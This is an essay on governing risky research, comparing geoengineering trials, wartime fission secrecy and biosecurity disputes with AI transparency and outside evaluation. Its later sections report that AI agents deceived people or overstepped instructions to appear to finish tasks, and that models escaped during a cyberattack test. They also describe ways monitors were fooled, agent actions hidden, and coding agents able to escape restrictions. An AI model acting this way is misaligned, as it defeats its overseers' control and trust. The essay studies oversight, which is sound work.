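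Harvard researchers proposed a more ambitious trial, SCoPEx, in 2014. They wanted to release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon and measure how the air's chemistry changed. In 2019, Harvard set up an independent committee to advise on safety, law, openness and public engagement. Talati, who sat on the committee, considers the arrangement unusually thorough but rather late.

In 2021 the team planned a flight in Sweden to test the balloon equipment, without carrying out the experiment itself. Leaders of the Sami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, strongly opposed it. The advisory committee recommended against going ahead, and the researchers called off the flight. They considered moving the project to the United States but cancelled it in March 2024.

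A team led by the University of Washington took the opposite approach in Alameda, California. In 2024 it began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, the USS Hornet, to study how the particles spread. Similar sprays might one day make clouds over the sea more reflective. The team had checked that the trial was legal, and Sikorsky and Ellison (2025) note in *Managing the Security Risks of Geoengineering* that no law required it to inform the city council. The team launched a public engagement campaign only after the experiment had started and the media had reported it. The council paused the trial and then stopped it. Independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

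A project with a formal committee and one that told local officials almost nothing were both cancelled. David Keith, a leading figure in SCoPEx, concluded that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way." Sikorsky and Ellison think the opposite, that early engagement would have protected both projects. Talati also thinks researchers should have involved local people sooner.

The three cases can't settle this. SCoPEx consulted too late to test early engagement, and Alameda shows only that it is a mistake to surprise a city council. The public record also overrepresents failures, because a trial that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in it. Talati herself reports that some outdoor work goes ahead in less visible settings.

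The trials in Sweden and Alameda posed very little physical danger, so the objections to them can't have rested on that alone. Many opponents of such trials object to the technology that might follow. This makes it awkward to consult the public about one experiment, because people asked about a few kilograms of chalk respond with their views on the future of the climate. An AI company that asked the public about one training run would probably have the same problem.

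### A public programme that asks first

ARIA has built engagement into its funding. Its programme on climate cooling has £56.8 million for 22 research teams, five of which plan outdoor experiments. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, the effects of an experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and teams can't release toxic materials.

Before choosing a final site, a team must identify the people its experiment might affect and start talking to them. ARIA then pays for local engagement, in which residents can help design the experiment. If it finds too little local support, it puts the plan on hold. The team commissions an independent environmental and legal assessment and shares the findings with the community. An independent committee reviews the evidence and advises ARIA's chief executive, who decides. ARIA publishes the advice and his reply, and the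 committee's members may criticise the decision in public.

The committee therefore can't stop an experiment, although it can embarrass applicants who ignore its advice. It also relies on what applicants tell it.

Two groups, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, wanted to test ways of thickening sea ice near Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, two communities in the Canadian Arctic. In December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the experiments on condition that ARIA confirmed they were legal and that engagement with local people continued. The committee also wanted ARIA to seek consent from two bodies that represent Inuit more widely, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami. The experiments were small, but the groups openly hoped to restore or preserve Arctic sea ice on a large scale, and the committee thought the wider bodies should have a say before that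 happened. It suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the work if their consent didn't arrive in time.

Nine days later, ARIA (2025) published the reply of its chief executive, Ilan Gur, who approved the funding. He was satisfied that both communities had given free, prior and informed consent. He told his staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the two wider bodies before the start, but only to work towards their consent over time. He also asked for an independent legal assessment, and for a review of the experiments if it found serious problems, but did not make postponement a condition.

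Gur treated the neighbours as the people who had to consent, while the committee also included people whom a later, larger project would affect. The committee's view makes more sense for AI, because the main risk of a new training method is what it makes possible. It is also harder to apply, because the people a later AI system might affect have no council to speak for them.

ARIA's process is the best working model of the engagement norm so far, but it has barely been tested on a hard case. ARIA has said that no outdoor experiment in the programme has taken place in the United Kingdom. Spraying seawater to brighten clouds is more controversial than thickening ice. It won't begin before 2028, according to OKDiario's *The sky could become a climate shield*, and ARIA has confirmed no British site for it.

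### Companies outside the norm

ARIA's rules cover only the research that ARIA pays for. Two private companies have gone ahead without them.

Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" at $10 per gram released. It claims that each gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Surprise, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Profit-seeking solar geoengineering exemplifies broader risks of market-based climate governance*, call the assumptions behind this claim dubious. Sikorsky and Ellison report that the company's unauthorised releases in Mexico led to a ban there, and that it then continued in the United States. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that by December 2026 the company had enough cash left for 13 months.

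Stardust Solutions is a more serious business. Two of its three founders used to work as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), it had raised $75 million by September 2026, including $60 million from a round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. The total is about as much as ARIA's entire programme. The company is developing its own reflective particle and, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), wants governments as its customers.

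At the end of 2025, Talati found no peer-reviewed research from Stardust, no outside oversight of the company and no sign that it had approached the communities its work could affect. The company was already lobbying the American government. It has since published guiding principles and a 14-page framework for safe experiments, which one specialist dismissed as generic.

Even Stardust's plans for outdoor tests are unclear. In March 2026, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that the company intended to begin outdoor experiments as early as April. A few days later, Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026), citing an interview in The Atlantic, reported that its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, had ruled out field tests until specific rules existed. Yedvab's statement is the better evidence, but people outside the company don't know whether he is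 keeping to it.

When only some actors follow an engagement norm, those who follow it can end up worse off. ARIA announced its experiments and received criticism from prominent scientists and formal requests for information, while Stardust kept quiet and, Talati observes, attracted little public attention until recently. This contrast gives reason to doubt that openness will spread by example.

Surprise and colleagues argue that calls for public deliberation overlook how much power private investors already have in the field, and they want bans on commercial geoengineering. Governments have a simpler way to influence Stardust. They are its only intended customers, so they could refuse to buy from it if it hasn't consulted anyone. They have much less of this influence over AI companies, which also sell to businesses and the public.

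Secrecy extends beyond companies. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes an October 2026 summit on climate intervention where more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research.

### The case for leaving small experiments alone

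Some researchers think that early geoengineering experiments need no special restrictions. Their simplest argument is that the physical risk is small, since SCoPEx would have released less material than an ordinary passenger flight. Small trials can also correct computer models and may reveal that a method doesn't work. Without them, a later generation might have to decide in an emergency whether to use geoengineering, with little idea of the dangers.

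These researchers also reject the idea of a slippery slope from research to use. Nobody has shown that geoengineering is more prone to it than other technologies. Many steps lie between a balloon flight and a global programme, and governments could stop at any of them. A programme large enough to change the climate would be impossible to hide.

The argument about physical risk seems right, but the worry about a slippery slope looks stronger than it did. In 2021 supporters of research could still say that no company was working on stratospheric cooling and that investors had shown no interest. They can no longer say this, because Stardust has raised $75 million. Talati adds a different reason for caution about strict rules. She expects that if researchers can't succeed in the open, the work will move to private companies or armed forces, where nobody can consult the public.

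For AI, the case against restrictive rules holds for most experiments, because a laboratory may test many small changes to its models and the public could not usefully discuss each one. The case fails for the largest experiments and for research that lets AI systems act outside a closed environment, because there may be no long series of visible steps at which someone could still stop the work. The AGU's approach, in which scrutiny increases with risk, would leave the small experiments alone and reserve consultation for these two kinds of research.

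### What the public has said about AI

The Oxford Principles allow research to proceed while researchers consult the public, but the most prominent call for public consent in AI would require that consent before development. The Superintelligence Statement, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

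The one-sentence statement doesn't define buy-in. It might require only a majority in an American poll, or it might require a vote in every country. The loosest reading would let one government claim to have met the condition, and the strictest would make the condition impossible to meet.

The polls do show that the public favours caution. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted around the time of the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. These results may overstate the public's caution, because the institute was campaigning for a ban and it is easy to agree that something should be proven safe first.

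In spring 2025, Gallup gave more than 3,000 American adults a harder choice in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological strength. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This survey is the stronger evidence of the two because its question included a trade-off and its sponsor had different priorities.

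Both polls cover one country and were taken before the break-in at Hugging Face. They also record first reactions to broad questions. A company can learn from them that most people want caution, but not whether those people would accept a particular experiment after hearing the arguments on both sides.

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people, who hear from experts and discuss a question before answering it. AI developers have tried looser versions of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later gave Claude 3 one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In 2025 OpenAI collected the views of about 1,000 people and changed parts of its published rules for its models' behavior.

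So public input has changed what developers do in small ways, but both exercises were about how a finished product should behave. There is no well-known case of a frontier developer starting, changing or dropping a line of capabilities research because of what a citizens' assembly recommended.

### Consulting people who don't know about the research

The engagement norm begins with notification, and its other parts depend on that. Alameda's council could stop the salt spraying because reporters had written about it and the ship was in the city's harbour. Nobody outside OpenAI could have objected in the same way to its cyberattack test in July 2026, because the public learned of the test only after the models had escaped.

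Telling people would not have been enough either. Hugging Face was the party most directly affected, but nobody could easily have picked it out beforehand from all the organisations with internet-connected computers. The people affected by geoengineering are often too numerous to consult, and those affected by AI may also be impossible to identify until they have been harmed.

A company can consult people about a kind of research before it plans a particular project. Talati notes that engagement over a field's priorities differs from engagement over a single trial, and the first reveals fewer secrets. A developer could ask a citizens' assembly under what conditions it may let unreleased models practise cyberattacks, or let AI systems run experiments that improve their successors. It could publish the conditions and promise to follow them, without giving rivals any technical details. The assembly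 would be answering a broad question about the research, as people in Sweden and Alameda seem to have wanted to do.

An assembly that met in January might not foresee what a model can do by July, so the developer would have to return to it with new questions. The developer would also decide for itself whether a secret project met the agreed conditions, and the public could hold the developer to those conditions only if someone outside the company saw the plans.

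## Disclosure of plans and open publication of results

The simplest way for a developer to let outsiders see its plans is to publish them. Scientists usually publish their results too, so that others can find mistakes and avoid repeating failed experiments, but publishing a method also makes it available to careless people.

### Plans, results and the means to repeat the work

Suppose a company wants to train a model that reasons in strings of numbers people can't read, instead of in English. It could announce the plan, publish its findings, or release everything others need to repeat the work.

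Announcing the plan gives outsiders a chance to object before the work starts. It reveals little about how to build such a model, although rivals learn that a leading company thinks the idea is worth trying. It may calm rivals who feared something worse, or it may prompt them to start similar projects. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams that knew more about their rivals usually took more risks.

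Publishing results lets other people check the company's claims, and a published failure can save them from repeating a dangerous experiment. How far publication spreads the capability depends on the result. A discussion published by the Future of Life Institute treats papers and data as less dangerous to share than code, because the code is hard to reconstruct from them. This is true of many AI papers, but a clear description of the Transformer was enough for skilled teams elsewhere to build their own.

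The means to repeat the work include the code, the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. *Who gets to understand AI*, from the American nonprofit Ai2, argues that researchers need all of this, along with copies of the model saved at different stages of training, to test a developer's claims about safety. Ai2 releases its own models this way. Such a release allows the most outside checking and gives rivals the least reason for suspicion, but it also spreads the capability fastest, because anyone with the weights can run the model without training it.

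### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

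By mid-March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy and doubted that a chain reaction would work, but after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's group then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the dates but not print the papers, and that cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

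Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris, refused. His team had already published its discovery of the neutrons, and in early April he cabled that he would go on publishing. Weart gives several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away.
- He expected somebody to break the agreement, and he needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power.
- Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
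- As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees with no authority over other physicists. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him.

A mistaken news release also led the French to believe that Americans had already announced the same discovery. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, blames only an early American publication. Weart's fuller account is more convincing because it draws on the cables and on the memories of Joliot's colleagues.

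On 22 April the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was somewhat too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Meanwhile, the Columbia group had also given up on secrecy. One refusal had been enough to end the agreement. This fits the unilateralist's curse, although Joliot acted partly from fear of losing credit and not only on his judgement of the danger.

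Withholding fission research worked better a year later. Szilard pressed the American government to act, but in April 1940 an admiral only suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organised a committee through the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, he circulated them to the other members, and the committee advised the editors whether to print them. A few people working on fission could still read the withheld papers. Breit told the authors that he expected their work to be published eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The scheme was voluntary, and the Smyth Report calls it very successful.

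The most valuable secret may have been a measurement by Fermi and a colleague, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish it. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war.

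Withholding results can hide a method but also make rivals more suspicious. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

Breit had two advantages that nobody would have in AI. Almost every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and by June 1940 their authors feared the same enemy. AI researchers can post a paper online without an editor, and a company can use a new method without writing a paper.

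### Review before publication in cryptography

American cryptographers tried a similar arrangement in peacetime, with less success. In the 1970s, university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a planned talk might break export law. In 1978 the government ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep his invention secret, six months after he applied for a patent, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It withdrew the order after protests.

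The NSA asked Congress for a law restricting such publications and didn't get one, according to a summary in the Encryption Compendium. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended voluntary review instead. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask authors to change a paper or not publish it, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. A five-member committee would hear disputes, but authors and journals could still publish whatever the outcome. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented.

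Some researchers submitted papers to the NSA, which seldom objected. But the practice never became widespread, and within a few years a law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, declared the system a failure. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers at the NSA's request, but an activist obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

Breit's reviewers were physicists who wanted the same outcome as the authors. Weak public ciphers made the NSA's work easier, but many cryptographers thought that banks and ordinary people needed strong ones. An AI company would have the same reason to distrust a rival or an intelligence service that decided what the company could publish.

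### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

Two research groups, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to learn whether the virus could start a human pandemic. *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish their papers when the American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them.

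In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments, because it thought misuse could cause harm on an extraordinary scale. Both groups revised their papers. In March 2012 the board voted for full publication of both, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 to 6 for the Dutch one.

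The majority reasoned that the revised papers and new evidence made the immediate danger look smaller, and that the results could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also noted that officials had found no practical and lawful way to give the full details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the choice of speakers at the meeting had favoured publication. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer, and the US government adopted new rules for funding such research.

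The board's first recommendation depended on a system for restricted sharing that did not exist, whereas Breit had a list of trusted readers from the beginning. The board also became involved only after the researchers had finished the experiments and the leader of the Dutch group had described his results at a conference. A published plan would have allowed the argument to happen before anyone made the viruses.

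### From GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI brought this debate to AI in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had trained their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Staged release gave people some time to prepare, but it could not stop others from building similar models once they knew roughly how.

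Leading developers have since become more secretive about their methods. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. That year, OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing safety and competition. The average score in Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

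When frontier developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long document about the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests they ran. California has required the largest developers to publish some of this information since January 2026. System cards reveal little about how to train the model. DeepSeek publishes much more about its methods. Ai2 releases nearly everything, but its models are well behind the frontier. Most announcements of future work describe broad goals, so outsiders seldom learn of a particular experiment in advance.

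Companies cite safety as a reason for secrecy, but competition is probably the bigger reason. *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, a post on the AI blog Interconnects, argues that as long as companies keep the weights of their best models private, most of the harm from openness so far has been to their competitive position.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guessed that companies were already waiting three to nine months to announce a new capability. He expected them to wait longer to announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He thought they would hide it because they would fear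 a public backlash, government intervention and faster competition, and would meanwhile use it to build something stronger.

Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to ignore, and each outside expert they consulted would increase the risk of a leak. Kokotajlo thinks such a group would most likely build a system that doesn't share its makers' goals, and wouldn't notice. If the system did obey them, the same few people would have enormous power over everyone else.

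He once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. His example is the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from Soviet spies.

Kokotajlo would still keep the weights away from terrorists. He wants companies to promise not to develop AGI in secret, and to take on duties that would make the promise hard to break:

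- Once a model reaches an agreed score, the company publishes the best results of its internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, a reasoned argument that its work isn't endangering the public, and lets its own staff criticise it openly.

He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks that companies and governments exaggerate this drawback. One reader replied that publicity wouldn't spread power, because the American government would take control of the project.

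The history of fission only partly supports Kokotajlo. Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, but it probably misled Germany about carbon. The secrets that mattered there were technical, though, and he mostly asks for disclosures such as safety cases and test scores, which teach a rival much less than a training method would. His proposals are therefore easier to defend than a general demand for openness. They depend most on his claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. If some rivals are holding back, news of a breakthrough could lead them to speed up.

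### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project went much further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the plan rests on a deal between the United States and China. Companies would keep developing AI, but in data centres open to inspectors from both countries and under a shared capability limit that would rise over time.

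Under that deal, the AI Futures Project recommends "total research transparency", which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes in detail. The public could see nearly all the code, experiments and training runs of every frontier project. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and have the same access as a company's own researchers. An academic could, for example, run an experiment on a half-trained model, or ask an AI system to search the records and report on a line of research.

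The model weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings would stay secured, and even the companies' researchers could not look at them directly. To make the weights harder to steal, data would leave the research centres at only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left.

Alexander says that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades. That seems too optimistic if the thief could use the whole connection, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about twelve days to send. Much of the protection would have to come from the public copy, which would force a thief to disguise the weights or send them in tiny amounts.

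Under full transparency, governments would see what each other's companies were doing, raise objections, and perhaps agree to ban a practice, so they wouldn't need to agree on every rule beforehand. One practice they might ban is having models reason in unreadable numbers, which researchers call "neuralese". Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in English so that people can monitor them, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does so first. With transparency, each company could check that its rivals weren't working on neuralese, and any company that did develop it would immediately have to share any advantage.

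Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that such transparency would make rules much easier to write. For a report on the risks at four companies, METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to the danger of AI acting against its developers' wishes. It could ask whether a company's models used neuralese (all four said no), but not for a detailed description of how the company trained them. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When METR could talk to more experts, they raised points it hadn't considered.

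Enforcement would also be simpler, because people could see whether a company was following a rule. Cotra thinks the rules could therefore be less precise. If a company found a loophole, researchers at competing companies would have the knowledge and the motive to point it out.

Her argument about writing rules is the stronger one because it comes from direct experience of how confidentiality slows an investigation. Her argument about enforcement holds only if people can see the research and someone acts on what they see. One critic of Plan A imagines a regulator with 200 staff that receives so many complaints about bias, unfair treatment and environmental damage that it doesn't respond to a risky new technique until companies everywhere have copied the technique.

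### What full transparency would cost

Cotra herself calls total research transparency "a very tall order". It would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. She expects governments will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

The proposal is partly intended to make companies lose intellectual property, because a company that can't keep a better algorithm to itself has less reason to hurry to find one. But the first company to use a new method might still profit from it before others caught up, and researchers who like to publish might find open laboratories more attractive. One of the people behind Plan A has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

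The loss of the American lead is harder to dismiss. A slower joint programme might be worth that loss, and Chinese spies may already know a good deal. But Wasil and colleagues point out that publication can't be undone, while a developer that keeps a secret can still publish it later. If the deal with China collapsed after five years, the United States would be free to act alone again, but China would still know the secrets it had published.

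Publication would also help covert projects. The AI Futures Project compared three ways of running the research data centres and made what it calls very rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centres | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except the secured material | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, edited reports, and researchers who come and go | About 47% |
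| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, with researchers living on site | About 14% |

These figures are guesses by people who say they aren't security experts. They suggest that openness adds little risk, since full publication would leak only 20 percentage points more than the filtered arrangement, because researchers remember what they have learned. But they leave out how long each leak would take, and a method that reaches a covert project after three years does less damage than one that arrives the same day.

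Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past efficiency gains required large amounts of compute, which is somewhat reassuring. Publishing such methods would do little for a group with eight chips, though it could help a secret state project a lot. The worst case is a method that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. Some critics of Plan A consider such a discovery likely and want governments to restrict publication instead. The AI Futures Project would rather stop companies from developing such methods at all, but researchers can't always tell beforehand which experiment will produce one.

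The AI Futures Project chose transparency because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects. That judgement is reasonable if the two governments inspect each other's data centres and limit what companies may build. But it does not justify one company publishing all its algorithms today, since less careful rivals could use them without limit. Kokotajlo's narrower list from 2025 suits present conditions better.

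### Delay, registration and sealed records

Delayed publication is the most familiar of several options between full publication and silence. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, usually gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The deadline prevents the maker from ignoring the problem, and the delay protects users. An AI training method has no equivalent of a software fix, so a delay would mainly protect the developer's lead and give others time to prepare safeguards. It makes sense for a developer to delay publishing methods but report dangerous behaviour at once, because other companies may be about to run the same experiment.

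Preregistration means recording the plan of a study before it begins. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. This makes it harder to hide a failed trial or to change its purpose once the results are in. An AI developer could register the aim of a large experiment, the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop, without revealing the method. But medical researchers comply because they need to publish in these journals, and an AI company has no such need. The company could also register a plan too vague to constrain what it does.

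If even the plan is sensitive, a developer can publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can check that it is the original. Wasil and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies store results in private repositories that record the date, and that each company set up a board to review the catastrophic risks of publishing a finding. Dated records solve the credit problem that troubled Joliot, because researchers can prove they were first without revealing their methods.

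A fingerprint of the plan spreads no knowledge, but it also doesn't let anyone read the plan and object to it. To hear objections in time, the developer would have to show the plan to outsiders who agreed to keep it confidential.

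## Assessment by outsiders under confidentiality

Frontier developers already show some of their work to outsiders in confidence. An assessor reads private documents, tests unreleased models and publishes a judgement that leaves out the secrets. Rivals learn little from such a judgement, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It had the report reviewed by METR, a nonprofit that later examined Anthropic's internal data. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to keep from the public. METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both documents went through several revisions. METR then said publicly that, on balance, Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions.

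Later assessments have followed similar steps, and the company controls more of them than the assessor does. The company decides which models and documents the assessor can see. The assessor chooses the questions, but the company decides how fully to answer them. The assessor then draws its own conclusion from the evidence, and the company can usually remove confidential details before anyone else reads it.

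### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under agreements that METR negotiated with help from its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. That seems right for internal deployment, since a model can do harm inside a company long before it is released, or even if it never is.

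METR asked whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. It was especially concerned about a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It split the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge the agents' means. One challenge was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves.

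To assess the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from published documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

To study what opportunity a misbehaving model would have, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. With modest effort, he disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. METR thinks the same attack would be very difficult for current models, because they need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

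METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

METR did not expect this reassurance to last, because it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also described the companies' monitoring systems as uneven in quality. The finding on motive depends partly on the companies' willingness to look for bad incidents and report them. METR had better evidence on written reasoning. Design information showed that each company's most capable model could not reason at length without writing out its steps, and METR also looked at scores on four benchmarks without written reasoning. But it relied on the companies' statements that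 they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

Readers outside METR can't examine all of this evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the published version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report as a visitor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", who would work inside the company continuously, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff. An embedded evaluator could therefore object to an experiment before it ended, which someone reviewing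 a finished report can't do.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's outside-review clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The wording also leaves companies much choice, because an auditor may check only whether a company followed its own rules, while an evaluator may assess whether those rules are adequate.

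State law can require a company to let in an outside auditor, through an audit duty like the one in Illinois SB 315. A public registry of auditors, like California's, can limit whom the company may hire. Neither measure makes an auditor independent if the company still selects and pays them.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its promise. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The partnership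 with the consulting firm Accenture was still at an early stage, and Anthropic was only discussing a role with Hugging Face.

OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it had tried a short version before making its promise. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its system for monitoring AI agents.

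Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in three weeks, two outside researchers with access to the code found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. These findings are good evidence that outsiders can notice things a company has missed.

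There is much less evidence on how embedded evaluation works over a longer period. METR published two detailed reports on Anthropic in November, but they came from an earlier project that Anthropic describes as separate from its embedded evaluators.

### What the public is allowed to read

The terms of METR's assessments in 2026 varied a great deal, even at the same company.

| Assessment | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
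|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May | Internal models and private information from four companies | Each company approved the non-public evidence used |
| Pilot at OpenAI, July and August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| Review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
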